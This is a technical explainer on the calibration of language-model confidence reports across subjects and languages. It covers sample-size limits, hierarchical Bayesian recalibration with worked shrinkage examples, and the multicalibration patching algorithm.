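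Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas* shows that even a fairly large study can establish little about one model. It covers 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 in each of six broad subject areas, with 46,157 answers left after exclusions. It uses AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration.

| Subject area | Mean AUROC over 33 models |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
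| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones best in applied subjects, such as law, medicine and accounting. This area ranked first in all 500 resamples of the questions. After correction for the 15 possible comparisons between areas, its lead was reliable over every area except factual recall, and no other difference was reliable. Applied subjects also had the lowest accuracy (82.8%), so easier questions don't explain their lead.

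These averages describe the 33 models together, and results for single models are much less certain. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is imprecise when a model gives few wrong answers. The median number of wrong answers for one model in one area was 20, and 28 of the 198 combinations of model and area had fewer than ten. The median interval for AUROC in a single combination was 0.202 wide, about twice the difference between the best and worst areas in the table.

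Cacioli also split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern across the six areas. The median correlation between halves was only about 0.16, compared with 0.868 for models' overall AUROCs. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 after three months, its AUROC in natural science rose from 0.555 to 0.709 on the same questions, but it had made only three errors in that area in the first run and four in the second.

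A resampled interval can be too narrow when a subject area has few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC in natural science is at chance level, with an interval of 0.470 to 0.497, but it depends on seven errors. All seven probably had the same high confidence, in which case resampling them could not show how much another seven might differ. Cacioli concludes that the difference between this AUROC and the one for applied subjects (0.889) is not sampling noise, but Arawjo warns against resampled intervals of this kind in small samples.

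Across models, the AUROCs of two subjects in the same one of the six areas are also no more strongly correlated than those of two subjects in different areas (0.173 in both cases). A model whose confidence is informative in law is therefore no more likely to have informative confidence in accounting than in physics. Before pooling data within such areas, it is worth checking whether their subjects behave alike.

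A model can have a high AUROC and still be very poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%, with an interval of 5.5% to 18.5%. Its AUROC was still 0.714, close to the better averages in the *Atlas*. The estimates were useful for deciding which problems to try first, but they were far too high to use as probabilities.

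### Calibration error by subject and by language

*Chinese Decision* (2026) measures calibration error in models that output a probability for each option. After a single correction for all subjects, the overall ECE was 0.28%, but it was between 1.1% and 4.0% in every domain. Confidence was still 1.4 points too high on general questions, but 1.1 points too low on medical questions and 2.0 points too low on financial ones, so the errors cancelled in the total. Differences between subjects can be larger in other tasks. For models trained to predict the quality of social-science research, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports an average ECE of 9.7% in communication and 20.0% in management.

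The direction of the error also depends on the model. *LADDER* (2026) compares eight leading models' estimates of their own accuracy in each of ten subjects with their actual accuracy. In engineering, GPT-5.4 estimated 80% and scored 53%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated 70% and scored 100%. But each subject had only 15 questions, so the measured accuracies are imprecise. In law, GPT-5.4 answered nine of 15 correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 36% to 80%. The upper end is just below its estimate of 81%, and about four of the 80 intervals in the study would miss the true accuracy by chance. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a similar contrast between models across four types of question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two.

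Researchers have more evidence on languages, partly because they can ask the same questions in each one. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models in 14 languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence grew most in Swahili, by 3.5 points, and hardly at all in Malay. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil.

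Some measured gaps are much larger. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages, where the model was underconfident. For Qwen3, which had training data in 119 languages, the figures were 12.1% and 13.7%. A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. In Yoruba, LLaMA3's ECE was only 8.2%, but its accuracy was 27.4%, barely above guessing among four options. On questions written for many languages and cultures, *MSQA* (2026) reports an ECE of 34.1% for GPT-5.2 and 39.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

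Some of these differences may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than their language or subject. On translated exam questions in 16 African languages, Grimbly found that ECE was 19 points higher than in English. But when the English set was limited to the hardest questions so that accuracy matched, ECE was 9 points lower in the African languages. Michael and colleagues isolated difficulty by asking models to guess a person's age at death to within a set number of years. For the narrowest range, mean confidence was 34.2%, while the actual chance of success was 9.6%.

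Translation can distort the comparison too. On a Tamil reading test, Du and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with a language model's translations of the same questions. The number of correct answers a question has also matters if confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with one correct answer to questions with six. LLaMA-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. A model could therefore look underconfident in a subject just because many of the questions have several correct answers.

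The cause of a subject's calibration gap matters if the test questions differ from the ones users ask. For example, if the maritime-law questions in the calibration set are unusually hard, a correction learned from them will be too large for users' questions. Otherwise, an overseer may not need to know the cause, because users experience the gap either way.

### What one model's results can establish

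The size of a detectable difference depends mainly on the number of answers per subject. For two subjects with $n$ answers each and accuracy near $a$, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The table assumes 85% accuracy and constant confidence. Confidence that separates right from wrong answers well makes the margins somewhat smaller.

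| Answers per subject | Margin on one subject's gap | Detectable difference between two subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±18 points | 37 points |
| 50 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 100 | ±7 points | 14 points |
| 250 | ±4 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | 4 points |

With 250 answers per subject, as in the *Atlas*, an analyst can therefore expect to detect a calibration difference of about 9 points or more between two subjects chosen in advance. Comparing all 15 pairs of six subjects raises the threshold to about 12 points. Detecting differences of 2 or 3 points, like many of those between domains or languages, would take roughly 2,000 to 5,000 answers per subject.

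Asking the same questions in both conditions helps, but small differences are still hard to establish for a single model. Du and colleagues used about 1,800 matched questions in each language. Models were more overconfident than in English in 301 of the 325 model-language pairs, but the increase was statistically reliable in only 167.

These figures are for the average gap in a subject. Calibration also has to hold at each confidence level. If 250 answers are spread evenly over five levels, each level has 50 answers and a margin of error of about 10 points.

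## Recalibrating with a hierarchical Bayesian model

Most subjects have too few answers to estimate accuracy separately at every confidence level. A formula with two adjustable numbers needs far fewer answers, because answers at all confidence levels help determine the same two numbers. Hierarchical Bayesian recalibration starts with such a formula and lets the two numbers vary by subject.

### One correction for all subjects

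The usual formula, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. If $C$ is the confidence report, the corrected probability $q$ satisfies

$$\text{logit}(q) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(C).$$

The intercept $\alpha$ raises or lowers all the reports, and the slope $\beta$ spreads them out or pushes them together. The reports stay the same when $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and every answer gets the same probability when $\beta = 0$. The analyst chooses the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers in the calibration set most probable. A report of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst first moves it to, say, 1% or 99%.

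Temperature scaling, a common alternative, adjusts only the slope. A positive slope alone cannot turn a report above 50% into a probability below 50%, so temperature scaling can leave a large error when a model is nearly always certain and seldom right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a case. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, a set of school science questions, the ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with both slope and intercept.

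Reports can have a low calibration error after this correction and still not be useful. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), logistic recalibration often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but it tended to compress the reports into a narrow range around the overall average. This compression is appropriate if the reports contain little information. The correction cannot add information, and with a positive slope it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

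In the running example, the single correction maps 90% to 90%, so all the errors within subjects remain.

### A separate correction for each subject

The hierarchical version gives each subject $s$ its own intercept and slope. For answer $i$ in subject $s[i]$,

$$Y_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i), \qquad \text{logit}(q_i) = \alpha_{s[i]} + \beta_{s[i]}\,\text{logit}(C_i),$$

$$\alpha_s \sim N(\mu_\alpha, \tau_\alpha^2), \qquad \beta_s \sim N(\mu_\beta, \tau_\beta^2).$$

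The first line means that answer $i$ is correct with probability $q_i$. The second line makes the model hierarchical by assuming that the intercepts of all subjects come from one normal distribution and the slopes from another. A Bayesian model also needs a prior for each remaining unknown, which is a distribution describing what values are plausible before seeing the data. The priors below are reasonable starting points.

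| Parameter | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_\alpha$ | average intercept over subjects | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| $\mu_\beta$ | average slope over subjects | normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 |
| $\tau_\alpha$ | how much intercepts differ between subjects | positive half of a normal, scale 1 |
| $\tau_\beta$ | how much slopes differ between subjects | positive half of a normal, scale 0.5 |

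The first two priors treat the model's reports as roughly right but allow for large errors. With a slope of 1, for example, the prior on $\mu_\alpha$ allows a report of 90% to correspond to an accuracy anywhere from 56% to 98% in an average subject.

The two $\tau$ parameters control the pooling. If $\tau_\alpha$ is close to zero, all subjects get almost the same intercept, while a large value makes each subject's intercept depend almost entirely on its own answers. At a value of 0.5, if the model is right 85% of the time on the average subject at some confidence level, its accuracy is between 77% and 90% on about two thirds of subjects. The fit estimates $\tau_\alpha$ from how much the subjects differ beyond what chance would produce. But four subjects provide little information about the spread of a distribution, so the prior on $\tau_\alpha$ matters when there are few subjects. Refitting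 with the prior's scale halved and then doubled shows how much the prior affects the results.

Manggala and colleagues use nearly the same model. They put the confidence itself into the formula instead of its log-odds, and they write each subject's intercept as a shared value plus a deviation. A more flexible version comes from Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, who corrected the scores of ordinary classifiers separately by sex, race or age group. Their formula is

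$$\text{logit}(q) = c_g + a_g \ln C - b_g \ln(1-C),$$

with all three parameters varying by group $g$. If $a_g = b_g$ this is the logistic correction again. Otherwise it can bend differently near 0% and near 100%, which suits a model that is overconfident only when it is nearly certain. They kept the same priors for all their datasets and groups, and report that the results changed little over a broad range of settings for the spread between groups.

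Pooling does more for the shape of the correction than for its level. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, worked out how small the average error can be for $m$ subjects with $n$ labelled answers each. They assume that higher confidence never means lower accuracy within a subject and that reports have the same distribution in all subjects. If the subjects' corrections differ only by a constant shift of at most $d$, the best achievable excess Brier score, apart from constant factors, is

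$$(mn)^{-2/3} + \min\{d^2,\ 1/n\}.$$

The first term is the error from estimating the shared shape using all the answers. The second is the error from each subject's own shift, which is $d^2$ if the analyst ignores the shift and $1/n$ if the analyst estimates it from that subject's $n$ answers. With 300 subjects and 16 answers each, the first term is about 0.0035 and the second can reach 0.06, compared with about 0.16 for a subject recalibrated on its own. Data from history and medicine can therefore help to establish how accuracy in maritime law rises with confidence, but not how accurate the model is in maritime law overall.

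### Fitting and checking the model

1. The analyst simulates data from the priors alone. If most simulated subjects have accuracies near 0% or 100%, the priors are too wide.

2. A program such as Stan, PyMC or JAGS then draws many sets of parameter values, in proportion to how well each set fits both the priors and the data. Together these draws approximate the posterior distribution. The program runs several independent sequences of draws, called chains, and discards the start of each. Ji and colleagues ran four chains and kept 200 draws from each. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, this took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer.

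3. The analyst checks that the chains agree. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. Successive draws resemble each other, so the analyst also checks the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* requires $\hat R$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400 for every parameter. A model that fails these checks has no usable output.

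4. Posterior predictive checks compare the fitted model with the data, subject by subject. For each posterior draw, the program simulates right and wrong answers for the whole calibration set and counts the correct ones in each subject and confidence band. If the real count falls outside nearly all the simulated ones, the formula does not fit that subject.

5. The analyst compares the hierarchical model with simpler ones by predicting answers left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with five laboratory tasks, chose between separate and partially pooled models in this way.

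6. For a new answer, the program computes $q$ from each posterior draw. The average is the recalibrated confidence, and the middle 95% of the values form an interval. The interval depends on the model's assumptions, so it is not a distribution-free guarantee.

The fourth step is weak for small subjects, where it matters most, because a few answers rarely show that the model is wrong. A fairer check leaves the subject out, predicts its result from the other subjects and compares the prediction with the actual result. Suppose the other subjects suggest a typical accuracy of 85%, with most subjects between 67% and 97%. About 9% of new subjects would then have six or fewer right answers out of ten, so the result in maritime law would not look unusual. The ordinary check, which also uses the ten maritime law answers to fit the estimate, would put the figure at 21%.

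### Overlapping attributes and subjects without data

The model can handle attributes that cut across subjects by adding an effect for each one. Let $z_i$ be 1 if question $i$ asks for a citation and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{logit}(q_i) = \mu_\alpha + u_{s[i]} + (\gamma + w_{s[i]})\,z_i + \beta_{s[i]}\,\text{logit}(C_i).$$

Here $u_s$ is the subject's deviation from the average intercept, $\gamma$ is the average effect of asking for a citation, and $w_s$ is how much that effect differs in subject $s$. Both deviations come from normal distributions centred on zero, so data from large subjects help estimate the citation effect in small ones. An attribute with many values, such as language, gets its own set of deviations, which statisticians call crossed effects. The model can also apply the effects of both medicine and law to a question on medical regulation. Each further attribute adds a few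 parameters instead of doubling the number of cells.

In the running example, asking for a citation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 2.5 in history and by 1.7 in medicine. The model can therefore attribute part of the poor result in maritime law to citations, since all ten questions there ask for one. But it will also make predictions for maritime-law questions that do not ask for a citation, and the calibration set has none of those to check the predictions against. If accuracy is 70% on maritime-law questions that ask for a citation, the drop seen in medicine would imply 92.5% accuracy on those that do not, and the drop seen in history would imply 96.6%.

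For a new subject, the program draws an intercept and slope from the common distribution. The estimate is close to that for the average subject, and the interval is wide because it includes the differences between subjects. Manggala and colleagues set the deviations to zero for a question outside all their groups, which gives a similar estimate but leaves out this uncertainty. Without pooling, the new subject would have no estimate of its own. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits a separate intercept and slope to language models' forecasts in each of three biomedical datasets, and notes that this cannot be done for a new type of experiment without labelled results. Whether the pooled prediction is better than none depends on how closely the new subject resembles the old ones.

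### Shrinkage in the running example

Since every report in the running example is 90%, the slope plays no part, and a simpler model shows the same pooling in a form that one can check by hand. Suppose that subjects' accuracies follow a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$ and strength $\nu$. A subject with $k$ right answers out of $n$ then gets the estimate

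$$\frac{k + \nu\mu}{n + \nu} = \frac{n}{n+\nu}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{\nu}{n+\nu}\cdot\mu.$$

The prior has the same effect as $\nu$ extra answers, of which a share $\mu$ are correct. A full hierarchical fit would estimate both values, but here we set $\mu = 0.85$, close to the average accuracy of the three larger subjects, and $\nu = 20$.

| Subject | Share correct | Weight on own answers | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
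|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.950 | 97% | 0.947 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Medicine | 0.850 | 94% | 0.850 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.767 | 82% | 0.782 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Maritime law | 0.600 | 33% | 0.767 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

The estimate for history barely changes, while the estimate for maritime law rises by 17 points. Ten answers are too few to tell whether that rise brings the estimate closer to the true accuracy in maritime law. The next table shows the root-mean-square error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy, for a subject whose true accuracy equals the prior mean and for one whose true accuracy is far below it.

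| Answers | True rate 0.85: own answers only | Pooled | True rate 0.60: own answers only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

With ten answers, pooling cuts the error for the typical subject by two thirds and raises it for the unusual one by an eighth. It lowers the error for any true rate between about 63% and 95%. Pooling looks worthwhile on these numbers, but overestimating a subject's accuracy has different consequences from underestimating it. Suppose answers below 75% go to a reviewer. If the true rate is 60%, the pooled estimate would be above 75% in 63% of samples of ten, compared with 17% for the subject's own share of correct answers. The organisation would then release answers that are wrong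 four times in ten. Pooling also reduces the chance of needlessly reviewing a subject that is right 85% of the time, from 18% to 1%.

The harm does not simply shrink as data arrive. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give a formula for the point at which a prior stops helping. If the prior's centre is a distance $\delta$ from the truth, its variance is $v$ and the variance of a single observation is $\sigma^2$, the prior helps at every sample size when $\delta^2 \le 2v$. Otherwise it helps only up to

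$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2 - 2v}$$

observations. For a subject at 60%, $\delta$ is 0.25 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.24, and a prior worth 20 answers has $v = 0.24/20$. This gives $n^* = 6.2$, so the subject is better off without pooling from its seventh answer on. With only a handful of answers, the subject's own share is so unreliable that even a badly placed prior improves it. With hundreds, the prior has almost no weight. The extra error is largest in between, at around 20 answers.

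### Why pooling helps the collection and can harm one subject

Statisticians have known about this trade-off for decades. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) describes a result that Charles Stein published in 1956. When three or more quantities are each measured once, with normal errors of equal variance, Stein's estimator pulls the measurements towards zero and has a lower total squared error on average than the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. In 1973 Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave a similar estimator that pulls the measurements towards their common average, as partial pooling does.

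Shrinkage helps because measurements are usually more spread out than the true values, since chance adds to the differences between them. The highest measurement is probably too high and the lowest too low, so moving both towards the middle reduces the total error. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) works through an example in which shrinkage reduces the summed error for ten hospitals from 10 to 4.5. The theorem guarantees only a smaller total, so each hospital's error does not necessarily fall to 0.45. It may even rise for some hospitals, because no estimator can improve on a single measurement for every possible true value.

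That guarantee weights errors equally across subjects. If some subjects matter much more than others, shrinkage may no longer reduce the weighted total, a point also made in the source of the hospital example. The theorem therefore offers little assurance to the marine insurer, who doesn't benefit from lower error in history. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) adds that, for quantities far from the rest, the method does much worse than estimating each one separately, and that a few such outliers also reduce the benefit for the whole collection. They make the subjects look more varied, which weakens the pooling for all of them.

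The number of subjects also matters. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) guarantees a lower total error only when there are at least four groups. The running example has exactly four, but one has 600 answers and another has ten, so their estimates are far from the equal precision that the classical theorem assumes.

Choosing what to pool after seeing the results is also risky. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) shows that shrinking towards a point picked from the data, without reliable knowledge of where the true value lies, will probably increase the error. An analyst makes this mistake by pooling maritime law with whichever subjects happen to resemble it in this sample. Analysts should therefore choose both the groups and how to pool them before seeing the results.

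### Ways to limit the harm

One remedy is a prior with heavier tails. In the logistic model, the analyst replaces the normal distribution of intercepts with a Student $t$ distribution, which makes extreme subjects less surprising and pulls their estimates less toward the average. In the simpler model, the analyst can assume that a subject follows the common distribution with probability 90% and could have any accuracy with probability 10%. The data then determine how much weight each possibility gets. Six right answers out of ten are too few data to show that a subject is exceptional, so they raise the probability of the second possibility only from 10% to 15%. The estimate falls from 76.7% to 73.9%.

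A cruder method caps the shrinkage. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* describes "limited translation" estimators, which never move an estimate more than a set distance from the subject's own result. With a cap of ten percentage points, the estimate for maritime law would be 70%.

Subject-level predictors instead give the model a better target. For maritime law, the target could be 75%, the accuracy on citation questions in history and medicine. Centring the prior on 75% instead of 85% also gives an estimate of 70%. The table compares these options for a subject with ten answers, when the prior is still worth 20 answers.

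| Method | Estimate after 6 of 10 | Error if true rate is 0.85 | Error if true rate is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers only | 0.600 | 0.113 | 0.155 |
| Prior centred on 0.85 | 0.767 | 0.038 | 0.174 |
| Heavier-tailed prior | 0.739 | 0.046 | 0.165 |
| Shrinkage capped at 10 points | 0.700 | 0.051 | 0.159 |
| Prior centred on 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.077 | 0.113 |

The heavier tails remove about half the harm to the unusual subject, and the cap removes most of it. Both keep most of the gain for the typical subject. Only the predictor turns the harm into a benefit, because it adds new information. It requires a characteristic that is known in advance and related to accuracy, and enough subjects to estimate that relationship. Four subjects can support at most one such predictor.

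Tests on problems other than confidence reports also favour priors that the data can override. Zou and Liu asked language models to suggest priors for small regressions. The suggested centre helped on six of 18 external problems and hurt on four. Setting the prior's width from the data cut the harm from a wrong centre to a quarter of the harm with a fixed variance of 1. A mixture of priors, weighted by how well each fitted the data, was safer than a rule that either accepted or rejected the suggestion.

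Imprecise priors make part of the error visible, though they do not reduce it. The analyst computes the estimate under every prior in a plausible set and reports the range of results. Suppose $\mu$ could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90 and $\nu$ anywhere from 5 to 40. The estimate for history then stays between 94% and 95%, while the estimate for maritime law ranges from 65% to 84%. An overseer can see from the wider range that the maritime law estimate depends mainly on the assumptions. A true rate of 60% would still fall outside that range, because every prior in the set is centred at 75% or higher.

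Li and Yang give a theoretical reason for such caution: even unlimited data from other subjects may not reveal the common distribution. If each subject has one labelled answer and half of these answers are correct, the model might be right half the time in every subject, or always right in half the subjects and always wrong in the rest. Both cases produce the same data, but the best prediction for a subject whose one answer was correct is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. With $n$ answers per subject and unlimited subjects, this ambiguity adds at most $2^{-n}$ to the Brier score, or about 0.001 for ten answers. With only a few subjects, ordinary uncertainty about the common distribution is a much larger problem.

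### Applications to language models

Of the applications to language models discussed here, only that of Manggala and colleagues corrects confidence reports. They add a binning step after the hierarchical regression. In their four MMLU comparisons, partial pooling lowered the calibration error within groups by at most 0.011 compared with a single regression for all groups, and in one of the four it raised the error slightly.

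*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, from May 2026, uses the same structure to correct a language model's grades, but the outcome is a score from 1 to 5 instead of right or wrong:

$$y_i \sim N(\alpha_r + \beta_r\, j_i,\ \sigma_r^2),$$

where $j_i$ is the judge's score, $y_i$ the reference score and $r$ the grading rubric. The experiment used 1,700 examples, 200 of them for testing. Correcting the judge with 100 labelled examples reduced its mean absolute error from 0.738 to 0.356 points. With 1,500 examples the error was 0.359, so a straight line had nothing more to gain from further labels. A neural network, which could fit a curve, improved from 0.340 to 0.320.

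These results don't measure the effect of pooling, because the experiment had only one rubric. The judge was also artificial. Its scores came from a formula that distorted the reference scores, which themselves came from GPT-4 rather than people. The method does provide a warning sign that carries over to confidence reports. If the posterior probability that a rubric's slope is below 0.3 exceeds 5%, the judge's scores may be nearly unrelated to the reference scores, and the recommended response is to investigate the judge instead of correcting its scores. A slope near zero in one subject would likewise mean that the model's confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones in that subject, though the log-odds scale would require a different cutoff.

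There is some direct evidence that pooling helps with ratings. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the people whose ratings they are meant to match use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted an intercept and slope for each rater and shrank them towards the average. Compared with a correction that used the population's slope for everyone, this lowered prediction error by 8.58% on PRISM, a dataset of such ratings, and by 9.66% on a dataset of harm ratings. Having many raters suits the method, but a typical organisation has far fewer subject areas than these datasets have raters. For judges that score many different tasks, *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists a joint correction across tasks as an open problem.

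*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, estimates how often a model succeeds and does not use confidence reports at all. Its model, HIP-LLM, is the Beta model of the running example with two further layers. Each subdomain has its own success rate, the subdomains of one domain share a mean $\mu$ and strength $\nu$, and these have priors of their own:

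$$\mu \sim \text{Beta}(a, b), \qquad \nu \sim \text{Gamma}(c, d).$$

The analyst gives a range for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Someone who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, with about the certainty that 30 to 100 past observations would give, could let $a$ run from 8 to 18, $b$ from 2 to 4 and $c$ from 3 to 10, with $d$ fixed at 0.1. HIP-LLM then reports upper and lower bounds on the posterior distribution. It pools only within domains, on the view that success in coding is weak evidence of success in law.

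The test covered four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two question sets for coding and two for reading and reasoning. Pooling related tasks is risky because a model's accuracy can differ widely between them. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on the other, although HIP-LLM treats both as parts of one domain. Two subdomains are also too few to estimate how much subdomains differ, so the priors largely determine how much pooling occurs.

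A simulation with a known overall success rate of 58.6% compared HIP-LLM with three other methods. With 100 to 1,000 answers per subdomain and the correct usage weights, HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical model, missed the true rate by 1.1 percentage points. Separate estimates with flat priors missed it by 0.8 points, and the errors across HIP-LLM's range were 0.4 to 1.2 points. The 90% intervals were more than five points wide, so these differences could easily be chance. For larger samples, HIP-LLM's reported medians (57.8% to 58.0%) lie below its 90% interval (58.3% to 60.2%). At least one of these must be wrong, which makes those results harder to trust. The comparison also measures error only in the overall rate, where errors in different subdomains can cancel. An overseer who wants to pool confidence reports by subject needs to know the error in each subject, especially the small and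 unusual ones, and neither of these studies measures that.

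## Recalibrating with a multicalibration algorithm

A multicalibration algorithm makes no assumption about how subjects are related, so an unusual subject with many answers gets its own correction instead of one pulled toward the corrections for other subjects. Small subjects are still a problem, but for a different reason than in a hierarchical model.

### Origin and definition

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to make predictions about people fairer. In one example, a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage. If people in one community repay less often on average, the bank could give everyone there the same low probability. Those predictions would be calibrated within the community, but the bank would turn down reliable borrowers who live there. Multicalibration requires calibration in every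 group that a simple enough rule, such as a combination of four attributes, can pick out from the bank's data. The reliable borrowers are one of these groups if such a rule can identify them.

Detommaso and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2024. In their definition, the squared calibration error of a group $g$ is

$$K(g) = \sum_p P(C = p \mid g = 1)\,\Delta_{p,g}^2, \qquad \Delta_{p,g} = P(Y = 1 \mid C = p,\ g = 1) - p.$$

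Here $\Delta_{p,g}$ is the gap between the share correct and the reported confidence $p$ among the group's answers at that level. The reports are multicalibrated to within a tolerance $\alpha$ if every group on the list satisfies

$$K(g) < \frac{\alpha}{P(g = 1)}.$$

Multiplying both sides by the group's share of the data, $P(g=1)$, shows that $\alpha$ limits how much the overall Brier score could fall from correcting every confidence level in that one group. A rare group has little effect on the overall score, so it can have a large error and still meet the condition. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the limits in the running example are as follows.

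| Group | Share of answers | Largest allowed error (square root of the limit on $K$) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 60% | 2.9 points |
| Medicine | 30% | 4.1 points |
| Asks for a citation | 21% | 4.9 points |
| Mathematics | 9% | 7.5 points |
| Maritime law | 1% | 22.4 points |

Looser limits for smaller groups make some sense, because sampling error grows at the same rate as a group gets smaller. For a model that is right 90% of the time, each limit in the table is about 2.4 standard errors of the share correct in that group. The definition therefore doesn't require more precision than 1,000 answers can provide, but it guarantees the marine insurer very little.

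In another definition, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set the same error limit for all groups but consider only groups above a minimum size. Tax and colleagues compare each group's error with the random variation expected in a calibrated model, which again allows larger errors for small groups.

### The patching algorithm

The basic algorithm is iterative grouped histogram binning. It has five steps.

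1. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, and the program rounds every report to a grid of about $1/\alpha$ evenly spaced values. For $\alpha = 0.0005$ the grid has steps of 0.0005.

2. For each group, the program multiplies the squared calibration error by the group's share of the answers. If no result exceeds $\alpha$, it stops.

3. Otherwise it looks at every combination of a group and a confidence level. For each one it multiplies the combination's share of all answers by its squared gap, and it picks the combination with the largest result.

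4. It changes the reports in that combination to the share correct there. This change is a patch. All other reports stay as they are.

5. It rounds the new reports to the grid and returns to step 2.

The output is an ordered list of patches. For a new answer, the program goes through the list in order and applies every patch whose group and confidence level match.

Each patch lowers the Brier score on the calibration set, apart from small effects of rounding. Suppose all the answers in a combination have the report $v$ and a share $\bar y$ of them is correct. Their average squared error is

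$$\bar y(1 - \bar y) + (v - \bar y)^2.$$

Replacing $v$ with $\bar y$ removes the second term and affects no other answers. The overall Brier score therefore falls by the combination's share of the answers times $(v - \bar y)^2$. Step 3 maximises this quantity, so the algorithm makes the patch that lowers the Brier score most.

This is also why the process stops. If a group is over the limit, its errors across all confidence levels add up to more than $\alpha$. There are about $1/\alpha$ levels, so at least one must contribute roughly $\alpha^2$ or more, and the next patch lowers the Brier score by at least that much. The score starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the number of patches is limited. Detommaso and colleagues give a bound of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, which is 16 million for $\alpha = 0.0005$, though the running example needs three.

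### Patching the running example

The running example uses five groups: the four subjects and "asks for a citation". All reports start at 90%. The calculation below treats the counts as exact and ignores rounding. Each entry for a group is the group's squared calibration error times its share of the answers, and this product must be below 0.0005.

| | Start | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
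|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.00150 | 0.00353 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 |
| Medicine | 0.00075 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 |
| Mathematics | 0.00160 | 0.00160 | 0.00160 | 0 |
| Maritime law | 0.00090 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Asks for a citation | 0.00519 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0848 | 0.0816 | 0.0800 |

Citation answers have by far the largest entry. Of the 210, 156 are correct, so the first patch lowers their reported confidence from 90% to 74.3%. This also brings medicine and maritime law within their limits, but the entry for history more than doubles. At 90%, confidence was 10 points too high for history citations and 8 points too low for the other history answers, and these errors had been cancelling each other. After the patch, confidence is too low for both. So the error in a single group can rise during the process, even though the overall Brier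 score falls.

The second patch moves the 500 remaining history answers to 98%. The third moves mathematics to 76.7%, and the algorithm stops. An overseer who reads every answer below 80% would have read none of the 1,000 before patching, but now reads 300 and finds 75 of the 100 wrong answers.

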